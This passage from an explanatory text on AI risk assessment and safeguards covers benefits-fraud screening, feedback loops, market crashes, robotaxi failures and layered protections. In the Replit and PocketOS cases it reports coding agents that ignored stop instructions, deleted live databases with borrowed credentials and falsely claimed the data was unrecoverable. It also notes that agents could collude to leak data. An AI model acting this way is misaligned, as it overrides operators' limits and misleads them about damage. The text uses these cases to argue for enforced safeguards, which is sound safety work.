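The second row suggests a bias against Dutch applicants, while the other rows suggest a bias against non-Dutch applicants. The figures imply that investigators judged about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data to need investigation, so the base rates differed, as in the example above.

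The city chose to equalise the third measure, the share of each group wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. But if the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of both groups, with base rates unchanged, a non-Dutch applicant who did not need investigation would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one.

To reduce the bias, the data scientists gave less weight in training to past cases of people with non-Western nationalities who had needed investigation, and more to those who had not. On the city's chosen measure, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. But the gap widened between full-time parents, who were already more likely to be wrongly flagged, and other applicants.

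In 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. The bias had also reversed. Dutch applicants were now more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. In November, the city official responsible stopped the project.

The extra flags probably arose because the model's threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. For example, if the pilot had wrongly flagged 100 of 800 women and 82 of 800 men, the rate for women would be 22% higher, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six even if the model were equally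 likely to wrongly flag women and men.

People involved in the project disagree about what it shows. It could be a success for assessment, since the city tested the system, found that it did not work and stopped before many people came to harm. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought the city should never have tested the model on real applicants. He objected to judging people by data on past behaviour, and warned that correcting one bias could leave others in place, such as bias against migrant women.

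Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that stopping it meant going back to caseworkers, whom the city's own tests had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. This is a fair objection to stopping a system solely because it is biased. But Smart Check also failed to reduce investigations or find more errors, so it offered little benefit to outweigh its bias. The pilot supports the decision to stop this version, but it does not show whether a better model would be acceptable.

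### Impact assessments

Amsterdam's human rights assessment is an impact assessment, in which an organisation records whom a system could affect and how, normally before using it. Once the postponed rules apply, Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will require public bodies to carry one out for most kinds of high-risk system they use, and will require the same of some private companies. The benefits office would have to describe how and how often it will use the agent, which groups the agent could harm, who will oversee it, and what the office will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. It would then notify the regulator of the results. Article 27 does not cover critical infrastructure, so it would not require an assessment from the water works.

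Canada's federal government has used a scored questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, since 2019. The version that Irigoyen and colleagues describe has 51 questions about risk and 34 about measures to reduce it. The score places a project in one of four levels. Level I requires only basic documentation, while Level IV requires outside peer review, plain-language explanations and a person who can override the system.

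Linking the score to specific safeguards makes the assessment harder to ignore, but it also gives departments a reason to aim for a lower score. A project that scores at least 80% on the questions about reducing risk has its risk score cut by 15%. This would lower a risk score of 55% to about 47%, moving the project from Level III to Level II. The department answers the questions itself, so a reviewer should check that the measures it reported are in place.

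ISO/IEC 42005, a voluntary international standard published in 2025, gives guidance on when to assess a system's impact, including the effects of foreseeable misuse, and how to document the assessment. Neither the standard nor Article 27 specifies how much harm should stop a project.

There is little evidence on whether these assessments change decisions. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment service, notes that few independent evaluations exist of AI that public bodies are using. In Amsterdam, consultation changed the design but not the decision to go ahead. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to use fewer inputs and drop age. In March 2022, the council called for the project to end, arguing that screening every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city's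 data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project, and it continued until the pilot produced bad results.

Another Dutch municipality stopped earlier. According to its entry in the Algorithm Register, it investigated whether its benefits model used information linked to nationality or origin, could not rule out bias, and abandoned work on an improved version. These cases suggest that an assessment has the most effect when it includes a test that the system can fail. Publishing the assessment is not enough. Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still includes the claim that it can select applications better than staff can.

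### Notice and appeal

Appeals can correct mistakes that testing missed, but only for people who manage to use them. Suppose the benefits agent suspends payment on every flag, and 80% of the 9,900 people flagged despite valid claims understand the suspension letter. If half of those appeal in time and 90% of the appeals succeed, 3,564 people get their payments back and 6,336 do not. An office that counted only successful appeals would miss almost two-thirds of its errors.

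Michigan's state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had failed to notify people properly, so they could not appeal in time. A useful notice includes what the office believes, the evidence it relied on, and how to correct a mistake. A claimant has nothing to check in "We have found an inconsistency in your claim", but if the notice reads "You reported earning £600 in March, but your employer reported £900", they can reply that the extra £300 was holiday pay from an old job. The evidence should come from the file, because a language model can write a convincing explanation that has little to do with why it flagged the claim.

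Who has to prove the case matters as much as the wording. Under Robodebt, people had to account for their income in fortnights several years earlier, and many would no longer have had their payslips. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that officials not recover a debt while someone is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows recovery. At the benefits office, the equivalent would be to continue payments until a clerk has decided the appeal. This would cost money when the claim turns out to be invalid, but the office could limit the cost by deciding appeals quickly.

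The Royal Commission also recommended a clear route to review, a plain-language explanation of how the automated process works, and publication of its rules so independent experts can examine them. Even with these protections, people may object to automation. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study of benefit recipients in which a hypothetical right of appeal increased trust in AI only slightly.

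An appeal protects other claimants only if the office looks for the same mistake in their cases. Australia's tribunal repeatedly ruled for individuals, but the government kept averaging other people's income. The Royal Commission therefore recommended that the agencies identify significant rulings and report them to senior officials. If someone at the benefits office wins an appeal because the agent misread holiday pay, staff should check every claim with holiday pay and correct any errors without waiting for those claimants to appeal. They should also check a random sample of unchallenged suspensions, since some of those claimants may not have understood the letter.

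## Anticipating effects that appear only in use

The benefits agent could pass every test of accuracy, security and fairness and still do harm once the office relies on it. Those tests use claims that people wrote before the agent existed. Once it is in use, claimants change what they write, clerks investigate different cases, and the office trains the next version on the results. Other organisations' software may react to the agent, and if many offices use the same model, they may all make the same mistake at once.

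### Systems that shape their own data

Suppose clerks investigate only the claims that the agent flags. The office's records then count the 200 invalid claims that the agent misses each year as valid. Suppose also that each new version learns from the previous version's records and catches 90% of invalid claims of the kinds identified there, but none of the others. The next version will catch 1,620 invalid claims instead of 1,800, and the version after that will catch 1,458. Managers would see recorded fraud falling while the actual number of invalid claims stayed at 2,000.

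*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses a similar loop in software that uses crime records to decide where to send police. Its model is an urn of red and black balls, with one colour for each of two areas. Each day someone draws a ball at random, and its colour decides which area the only officer visits. The ball goes back in the urn, and if the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in too. An area with more recorded crime therefore gets more visits, which produce more recorded crime.

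If a visit finds a crime 10% of the time in one area and 11% of the time in another, the second area eventually gets almost all the visits. Splitting visits in proportion to crime would give it 52%. Even if the two rates are equal, the urn does not reliably settle on an equal split. When it starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely.

Ensign and colleagues also simulated two districts of Oakland, California, using past crime records and estimates of drug use. The busier district had 57% of the drug use, but the simulated police ended up going only there. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error but did not remove it. Discounting crimes in the places police visited most fixed the problem. If 90% of visits are to one area, the software ignores 90% of the crimes that officers discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other area.

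This simulation assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. Ensign and colleagues warn that the correction might not work without that assumption. But the assumption favors the software, and the feedback loop still appears. Every recorded crime in the model is real and no officer is prejudiced, so checking the records for errors would not reveal the problem.

The benefits office could break its own feedback loop by investigating a random sample of unflagged claims, but the sample would have to be large. Checking one in 100 of the 188,300 unflagged claims would take 1,883 investigations and find about two invalid claims on average, with a 13% chance of finding none.

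### When retraining settles

Developers often retrain a model when its data changes. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues worked out what happens when the model itself causes the change. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Economists have studied such predictions since at least 1928, according to *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026).

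In ordinary machine learning, the developer looks for the model with the lowest average error on a fixed set of data. Here, each model θ produces its own data, D(θ), because people act on its predictions. Retraining finds the model that best fits the data produced under the previous one:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average error on D(θₜ)

A model is stable if retraining it on its own data gives the same model back.

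One of the paper's examples is a bank that charges risky borrowers more interest, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose that 6% of a group would default anyway, and that each percentage point of predicted risk adds 0.4 points to the default rate through higher interest. In a contrasting case, suppose a navigation app predicts the chance of a jam on a bridge. If it predicts 50% or more, drivers avoid the bridge and there is no jam, but if it predicts less, they all take the bridge and cause a jam.

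| Version | Bank's predicted default rate | Actual default rate | App's predicted chance of a jam | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0% | 8.4% | 100% | No jam |
| 2 | 8.4% | 9.4% | 0% | Jam |
| 3 | 9.4% | 9.7% | 100% | No jam |
| 4 | 9.7% | 9.9% | 0% | Jam |

The bank's prediction settles at 10%, but the app's keeps alternating, and retraining it more often only makes it alternate faster. A constant prediction of 50% would have a smaller error, but retraining does not reach it because each version fits only the data from the previous version.

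Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a single stable model if:

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity, ε, is the most the data can shift per unit of change in the model. γ is a lower bound on how sharply the error curves upwards as the model moves away from its best setting, and β is an upper bound on how fast the slope of the error changes when the model or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. Both examples use squared error, for which γ and β are equal, so the distance is guaranteed to shrink only if ε is below 1. At the bank, ε is 0.4, and the distance from 10% shrinks from 4 points to 1.6 and then 0.64. For the app, ε has no upper limit, because a tiny change in a prediction near 50% can turn a jam into an empty bridge.

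If a system does not meet these conditions, retraining may still settle, but *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that there is no guarantee. Large neural networks generally do not meet these conditions. The theorem also assumes that people always respond to the same model in the same way, but fraudsters can change their response as they learn.

A stable model can still be harmful. The bank's final prediction is exactly right and would pass any accuracy check, yet the bank's own interest rates cause four of the ten percentage points of default. Choosing the model with the lowest error does not solve this. In another of the paper's examples, a coin's bias depends partly on the prediction. With one choice of numbers, retraining settles on a correct prediction of 75% heads. Predicting 83% gives a slightly lower average error, even though the coin then lands heads only 77% of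 the time, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. A reviewer should therefore ask what the outcomes would have been without the model, as well as how well the model predicted them.

### People who adapt or select themselves

People also change their behaviour to get a better result. If advisers notice that the benefits agent rarely flags claims with a typed covering letter, both honest and dishonest claimants will start attaching one, and the letter will no longer help to tell them apart.

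People can exploit a system's errors without changing anything about themselves. Zillow, an American property website, ran a service, Zillow Offers, that bought homes directly from their owners and resold them, using an algorithm to help price them. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). In November, Zillow (2021) announced it would close the service and cut about a quarter of its staff. It had written down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for.

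An owner can accept an offer that is too high and refuse one that is too low. Suppose a company makes offers on 100 homes, each worth $300,000. Half of its offers are $15,000 too high and half are $15,000 too low. If all 50 owners with high offers accept, but only ten of those with low offers do, the company buys 60 homes and overpays by an average of $10,000 per home. A test on all 100 homes would not reveal this, because the average error across all the offers is zero.

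Economists call this adverse selection. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020), in *Why Is Intermediating Houses So Difficult?*, analysed it in companies of this kind 11 months before Zillow closed its service. Tomasz Piskorski, who co-wrote the paper, writes for Columbia Business School that sellers accept about 3% less on average for a quick sale, which gives the buyer some margin for error. But a valuation error of just above 5% can attract enough owners of overpriced or problematic homes to make the business collapse.

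How much adverse selection contributed to Zillow's losses is uncertain. The company blamed the difficulty of forecasting prices, and Lichtendahl and Boatright (2022) present adverse selection as one possible reason in a business-school case. Zillow could have investigated by comparing its offers with later sale prices, both for the homes it bought and for those whose owners refused. If the refused homes sold for more than Zillow had offered and the homes it bought sold for less, adverse selection would be a likely cause. If both groups sold for less, a general forecasting error would be more likely.

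Zillow also publishes price estimates that buyers and sellers can see. If an estimate is too high and a buyer relies on it, the sale appears to confirm the estimate. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023) used updates to the algorithm to study how far sale prices follow these estimates. Its model suggests that this feedback loop makes pricing algorithms overconfident.

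### Automated systems that react to one another

On 6 May 2010, thousands of American securities lost as much as 15% of their value within minutes and then recovered. According to the regulators' joint report, an investor triggered the fall by using an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the algorithm sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

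High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then rapidly traded them among themselves. The report called this a "hot potato" effect, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Trading volume rose although there were few new buyers. If volume doubles from 10,000 contracts a minute to 20,000, an algorithm set to sell 9% of volume doubles its sales from 900 a minute to 1,800. Between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m. the price of the futures fell by about 3%, and the most intense part of the crash followed.

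Testing the selling algorithm on records of earlier days could not have shown this, because traders in old records do not react to new orders. An assessor could still have asked what would happen if volume rose without an increase in buyers, and required the algorithm to pause after the price fell by a set amount. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that some people in the industry doubted the regulators' account that "hot potato" trading explained the crash.

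AI agents could produce similar effects in work that is now slow. Suppose claimants use AI assistants that automatically resubmit any claim the benefits office rejects. Anyone with an assistant, including people with no plan to defraud the office, could then make the repeated attempts that help a fraudster get past an inconsistent agent.

*Institutional AI* (2026) cites a classification by Hammond and colleagues in which agents can fail to coordinate, come into conflict or collude. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says that specialised agents may together gain a dangerous ability that none has alone. At the benefits office, one agent might be able to read medical files but not send letters, while another can send letters but not read the files. If they exchange messages, they could send out someone's medical details.

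*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports experiments on groups of agents and concludes that nobody can predict a group's emergent failures from studying one agent alone. The evidence so far comes mostly from simulations and imagined scenarios, so it is more useful for deciding what to test than for estimating how often these failures will happen in practice.

### Many copies failing together

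Waymo's cars treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo designed this confirmation procedure when its fleet was smaller. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with unpowered lights that day, but that so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up.

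A long queue can form when requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. Suppose staff can answer 20 requests a minute from cars and normally receive ten. If the rate rises to 30, the queue grows by ten a minute, and after an hour 600 cars are waiting. The last of them will wait half an hour. Testing one car at one dark junction would not reveal this problem, because that car would wait only a few seconds.

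*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the consequences. Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area, and they stopped for more than two minutes on 1,593 occasions. Most moved off without anyone having to collect them, but one delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. An emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold. Some stopped cars blocked others, according to Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, so staff may have had to free them in a particular order.

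Shared errors can also affect the same person repeatedly. Suppose someone with valid claims applies to three offices, each of which wrongly flags 5% of valid claims. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three flag this person is one in 8,000. If the offices use the same model and it processes the claims similarly, the chance could be as high as one in 20. Each office's error rate is 5% in both cases, so an assessor has to ask who else uses the model and whether people it rejects have an alternative.

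### Ways to look ahead

A causal-loop diagram can help a team anticipate feedback. The team writes down the quantities that matter and draws an arrow wherever one affects another. Each arrow gets a plus sign if the two quantities move in the same direction and a minus sign if they move in opposite directions. A loop with an even number of minus signs, or none, reinforces a change, and a loop with an odd number counteracts it. For the flash crash, the arrows would run from the algorithm's sales to reselling by fast traders, then to trading volume, and back to the algorithm's sales. All three arrows have plus signs, so the loop reinforces any increase in sales.

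The diagram gives the direction of an effect but not its size. The bank's loop has only plus signs too, but it settles because each effect is weaker than the one before. Long delays can make even a counteracting loop overshoot, as the chlorine controller does at night.

The team can also hold a premortem, in which members imagine that the project has already failed and ask why. At the benefits office, each person might explain in writing why the office abandoned the agent after two years. A clerk might suggest that colleagues had lost the skill to judge difficult claims, and a welfare adviser might suggest that people with valid claims had stopped applying. At Zillow, a good prompt would have been to ask who gains from each kind of error. The exercise is only useful if someone turns the answers into limits, tests or things to watch for after release. For driverless cars, San Francisco wants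 regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and drills in which companies and public agencies rehearse those plans.

Some effects can be measured only with a trial. Suppose the benefits office has 20 branches and introduces the agent at ten of them, chosen at random. Over six months, applications fall by 8% at those branches and by 5% at the others, so the agent's estimated effect is a fall of three percentage points. Without the comparison group, the office might have attributed the whole 8% to the agent, or attributed it all to the economy and missed the agent's effect. Accuracy tests would not reveal the effect, because people who never apply are not in the data. With only 20 branches, however, a difference of three points could be due to chance, so the office should check how much branches usually differ.

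Randomising by branch is better here than randomising by claim. If the agent handled half the claims at every branch, rumours about it could discourage all claimants equally, and the comparison would show no difference. Rumours may still spread between branches, and a trial at ten branches cannot show whether the appeals tribunal could cope with cases from all 20. The office can introduce the agent in stages and calculate before each stage whether staff could handle the extra appeals, even in a bad week.

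### Estimating what a pilot missed

A pilot also gives some information about failures it did not find. Suppose the benefits office runs the agent on 10,000 claims and sorts its failures into types, such as misreading holiday pay. Some types appear many times, and 12 appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next claim will show a new type:

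types seen exactly once ÷ claims = 12/10,000 = 0.12%

This follows from comparing each claim in the pilot with the other 9,999. Twelve claims had a failure that none of the others had, so a claim picked at random from the pilot has a 12 in 10,000 chance of showing a failure not seen in the rest. The chance that the next claim shows a new failure should be about the same.

At that rate, the office could expect up to about 12 new types in the next 10,000 claims. The rate should fall as the office discovers more types. The estimate is rough, because a count as small as 12 could easily have been seven or 18 by chance. If no type had appeared exactly once, the formula would give zero, even though undiscovered types might remain. The formula also doesn't estimate how serious the new failures would be.

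The estimate assumes that later claims are independent and come from the same mix as the pilot, and that staff notice every failure and sort failures consistently. A team can lower the result without improving the agent by merging several rare failure types into one, so a reviewer should ask for the full list of types. The assumption about the mix fails when a system moves somewhere new. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars keep meeting unexpected situations as the company expands to 15 American cities and beyond. The assumption also fails if people change their behaviour because of the system, so the estimate accounts for failures the pilot missed but leaves out any that the agent's arrival will cause.

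### Whether anyone could have known

Companies often describe these effects as unforeseeable, sometimes with some reason. Nobody could have calculated from one car's behaviour how many cars would request help in a particular blackout. Waymo's procedure had worked in smaller outages, which was reassuring. Hindsight also makes warnings look better than they were, because people remember the ones that came true.

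The record in San Francisco suggests that some problems could have been foreseen. In May 2023, the city's transport and planning agencies warned the state regulator that an error by one Waymo car could be repeated by all of them (*San Francisco Comments on the Draft Resolution*). They asked for limits on area, hours and fleet size, which the regulator would relax as performance improved. In August, the regulator approved the service without any of those limits. The next night, a line of cars from Waymo's competitor Cruise blocked streets. A Cruise manager blamed an overloaded phone network near a music festival, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Francisco’s North Beach streets clogged as long line of Cruise robotaxis* (2023).

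More than two years before the blackout, Aaron Peskin, president of the city's Board of Supervisors, warned that a power cut or natural disaster could leave such cars congesting the streets just when emergency vehicles needed to get through (InsideEVs' *Cruise AV Robotaxis Block SF Street, Connectivity Issues Blamed*). He was right about the outcome, though his concern was phone networks rather than a queue for confirmation. A more direct warning came in June 2025, when city dispatchers made five calls to Waymo's hotline during an emergency, lasting 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response.

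Buchak and colleagues had also described the danger of adverse selection before Zillow's largest losses, and lawyers had warned the Australian government about Robodebt before it began. These cases were not chosen at random, so they cannot show how often people foresee such effects, but they suggest that the kind of failure is often predictable even when its date and size are not. An operator that knows only the kind can still limit how fast it expands, plan extra staff for a surge and decide what would make it stop. A reviewer can ask the operator for a dated list of the warnings it received from staff and outsiders, and what it did about each.

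## Choosing safeguards

Safeguards differ in how much they depend on the AI, or a person, behaving well. Telling the benefits agent not to change bank details works only if it follows the instruction, whereas denying its account permission to change them prevents this whatever the agent does. Article 9 of the EU's AI Act similarly puts design changes first.

### A ranking of safeguards

The safeguards at the top of this table depend least on good behaviour.

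| Safeguard | The water works | The benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazardous action | A chlorine valve is too narrow to pass a dangerous dose | The agent's account cannot change bank details |
| Limit authority and rate | The controller can change the dose only slowly and within a fixed range | Ordinary software allows at most 60 suspensions a day |
| Make actions reversible | A tank holds treated water before it enters the main | Each suspension takes effect a week after the claimant gets notice |
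| Add an independent shutdown | A hard-wired circuit stops the chlorine pump at a set level | Separate software locks the agent's account if it opens too many files |
| Monitor and fall back | A conventional controller takes over | Payment continues and a clerk takes the claim |
| Require approval | Staff confirm any large change in dose | A clerk confirms each suspension |
| Warn | An alarm sounds | A notice reminds clerks that most flags are wrong |

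Limiting how often a system can take an action is useful even when nobody knows what will go wrong. The benefits agent flags about 45 claims per working day. If a faulty update made it suspend every claim, about 770 people a day would lose their income without a cap, compared with 60 a day under the cap.

Even a physical limit needs checking against the operating conditions. At the water works, water takes ten minutes to cross the tank by day and an hour at night, so the flow at night is a sixth of the daytime flow. A valve that can add at most five milligrams of chlorine per litre by day could therefore add 30 at night. A valve narrow enough to keep the night dose to five could add only 0.8 by day, below the target of one. The operator could instead gear the chlorine pump to the water meter, so that less water always means less chlorine.

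The safeguards near the top usually make the system less useful. For example, if the benefits agent cannot suspend payments, clerks have to make every suspension. A sensible team therefore starts at the top and moves down only for a reason it records. If a plan contains only warnings and approvals, a reviewer should ask which stronger safeguards the team considered and why it rejected them.

### Systems that lacked a limit

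Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because no automatic limit stopped a faulty program. The program was conventional software that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US markets regulator, the SEC, explains that a technician failed to copy an update to one of eight servers. The update reused a setting that had once switched on an old function, which was still installed on that server. The old function no longer counted how many shares it had traded, so it kept sending orders after filling the customers' requests. In 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades.

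Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but no software enforced it. Staff had to watch a screen that did not display the limit and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had bought and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. At the average rate these trades accumulated, its position would have passed $2 million in under a second. An enforced limit would have stopped the trading almost at once, faster than any person could have reacted.

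The SEC points out that a second technician could have noticed the missed server. That check would have depended on another person being careful and caught only this type of mistake. A program that halted trading when more orders left the system than had entered it would have caught many other types. Knight's staff had reviewed the firm's controls the year before, but they mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. They did not consider what would happen if the trading program malfunctioned.

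In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to the software community SaaStr, which reports that the database held 1,206 records about executives. The agent had kept changing code despite instructions to stop, eleven of them in capital letters. It also wrote that nobody could restore the data, but SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, recovered it. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Lemkin described the program as a demonstration that contained real data.

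At the time of the deletion, Replit used the same database for testing and for live data. Its chief executive said the deletion "should never be possible" (Fortune, 2025) and announced that the company would separate the two. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and can read only a copy of it. This restriction would have prevented the deletion regardless of what the agent did. If the agent removes a column from the test database, though, publishing the app also removes it from the live one. Replit's software flags changes that could delete data and waits for the user to approve them, so preventing such a loss depends on the user reading the warning.

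PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, lost its live database on 24 April 2026. The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login details. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, in nine seconds.

Published accounts of the damage differ, mostly because they date from different times. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane) gives the founder's account from the next day, which says that the backups were gone too and that the newest copy he could restore was three months old. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab) gives Railway's account from a few days later, which says that the company had recovered the data, that it had separate off-site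 backups, and that the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that both companies now say the data is back. Railway restored it within about 30 minutes of its chief executive stepping in.

The founder and the supplier also disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full access. Abdelwahab replied that customers could restrict a token to one project or environment, but admitted that the set-up process did not make this obvious. Crane had created the token only to manage web addresses, so a token limited to that task would have stopped the agent.

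A delay would also have prevented the loss. Railway already kept volumes for 48 hours after users deleted them on its website, but the programming interface that the agent used deleted them immediately. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained this difference to another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the interface. The agent deleted the volume even though its instructions forbade destructive commands, which led Crane to call such instructions "advisory, not enforcing". The Replit case also supports Crane's conclusion.

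### Layers of protection at the water works

A serious hazard usually needs more than one safeguard. Layers-of-protection analysis (LOPA) gives a rough estimate of whether the safeguards are enough together. The analyst starts with how often something goes wrong, then multiplies by the chance that each safeguard fails when needed. To count as a layer, a safeguard must prevent the harm without help from the others, and whatever started the problem must not disable it. The operator must also be able to test it.

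At the water works, the controller's ten-month trial could not rule out a rate of up to 3.5 unsafe doses a year.

| Layer | Chance of failing when needed | Overdoses a year that get past it |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.5 |
| Software limit on the dose | 1 in 10 | 0.35 |
| Staff response to an alarm | 1 in 10 | 0.035 |
| Hard-wired trip that stops the pump | 1 in 100 | 0.00035 |

The design would result in one overdose about every 2,900 years. The operator accepts one every 10,000 years, so the design's overdose rate is about 3.5 times too high.

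If the dose limit and the alarm use the same sensor, the analyst should count them as one layer:

3.5 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 0.0035 overdoses a year, or one in about 290 years

An alarm with its own sensor may still not count as a separate safeguard. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, limits the risk reduction that can be claimed for a plant's ordinary control system to a factor of less than ten. According to the Health and Safety Laboratory (2016), a British government laboratory, the definition of that system includes what its operators do. If the dose limit and the alarm both run on the control system, a strict reviewer would still count them as one safeguard. The operator should therefore also run the alarm on equipment separate from that system.

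With the two layers properly separated, the trip would have to fail less than once in 350 times to meet the target. The operator may be able to achieve this by testing the trip more often, since a stuck valve goes unnoticed until someone tries to close it. If faults like this arise at a steady rate, the average chance that the trip is broken when needed is roughly:

failure rate × time between tests ÷ 2

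Suppose the trip breaks once in 50 years on average. With yearly tests, the chance that it is broken when needed is 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2, or one in 100. With a test every three months, the chance is one in 400, and the overdose rate falls to 0.0000875 a year, which meets the target. But if the limit and the alarm still count as one layer, the rate is almost nine times the target even with the extra tests.

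Keeping the conventional controller in charge would make the target easier to meet. IEC 61511 lets an analyst assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously as rarely as once in 100,000 hours, or about once in 11 years. At that rate, a separate alarm and the trip with yearly tests would reduce overdoses to 0.00009 a year, without counting the dose limit. This is a strong argument for letting the learned controller only suggest doses.

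The accuracy of the result depends on the failure rates used. The earlier fault tree used a rate of one missed alarm in 100 for staff, while this calculation uses one in ten. The Health and Safety Laboratory's sources for human error rates include a site's own records, records from similar sites, prediction methods and generic published figures. An analyst who wants to claim one in 100 should have records from the site or a similar one. Fearnley, a safety consultant, warns that many early analyses gave their layers more credit than reviewers would now accept.

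### Safety integrity levels

Engineers use safety integrity levels, or SILs, to state how dependable a safety function must be. The international standard IEC 61508 defines four levels. The table below shows the ranges given by Intertek (2026), a testing company, and the last column converts the hourly rates into years.

| Level | Function that acts only when needed: how often it fails | Function in continuous use: how often it fails dangerously |
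|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 time in 10 to 1 in 100 | Once in 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 time in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | Once in 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 time in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Once in 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 time in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Once in 11,400 to 114,000 years |

At the water works, a trip that fails one time in 400 would fall within SIL 2. The dose limit and the alarm each reduce risk only by a factor of ten. *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low/undefined safety integrity*, guidance from Britain's safety regulator, HSE, calls such functions "sub-SIL". Without any other layer, the learned controller would need SIL 3, close to the boundary with SIL 4, to meet the target of one overdose in 10,000 years.

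A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a whole function, from the sensor to the valve, so an expensive sensor cannot make up for a valve that often sticks. The standard also requires evidence of how engineers specified, designed and checked the function, so a low measured failure rate is not enough for a SIL.

This is one reason a learned component rarely earns credit as a protective layer. Suppose the works wants to use a learned detector to recognise overdoses. By the rule of three, the detector would have to catch about 30 simulated overdoses without a miss to support a failure rate of one in ten, and 3,000 to support one in 1,000. That much testing is feasible, but the result would apply only to that version of the detector and to overdoses like the simulated ones.

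A learned detector may also fail at the same times as the controller it is meant to check. Suppose that both learned from the same records. The detector misses 1% of overdoses in familiar water but 50% in unfamiliar water, where 60% of the controller's overdoses occur. Its real failure rate would then be:

0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 1% = 30.4%

A test using only familiar water would suggest that the detector cuts overdoses by a factor of 100, but the true factor would be about three. The detector could still be worth having, as long as the operator does not rely on it to meet the target.

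ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report also known as TR 5469, describes properties, risks and methods for using AI inside a safety function, using conventional safety functions to protect equipment that an AI controls, and using AI to develop safety functions. Its successor, TS 22440, will cover the same uses. Part 1 will contain requirements, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. BSI says the series will also address how security threats affect safety. Part 3 will give examples, and a page on ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* lists it as a committee draft whose comment period closed in April 2026. If a supplier claims to comply with TS 22440, an assessor should ask which part and which version.

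### Runtime assurance

An operator can sometimes use a learned controller safely without proving that the controller itself is safe. In runtime assurance, a monitor checks the system as it runs, and a simpler controller takes over if the system reaches a set boundary. Engineers still have to verify the monitor, the switch and the simpler controller, but they can design all three to be easy to analyse.

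The boundary has to leave enough time for the handover:

boundary = safe limit − fastest possible rise × time to take over

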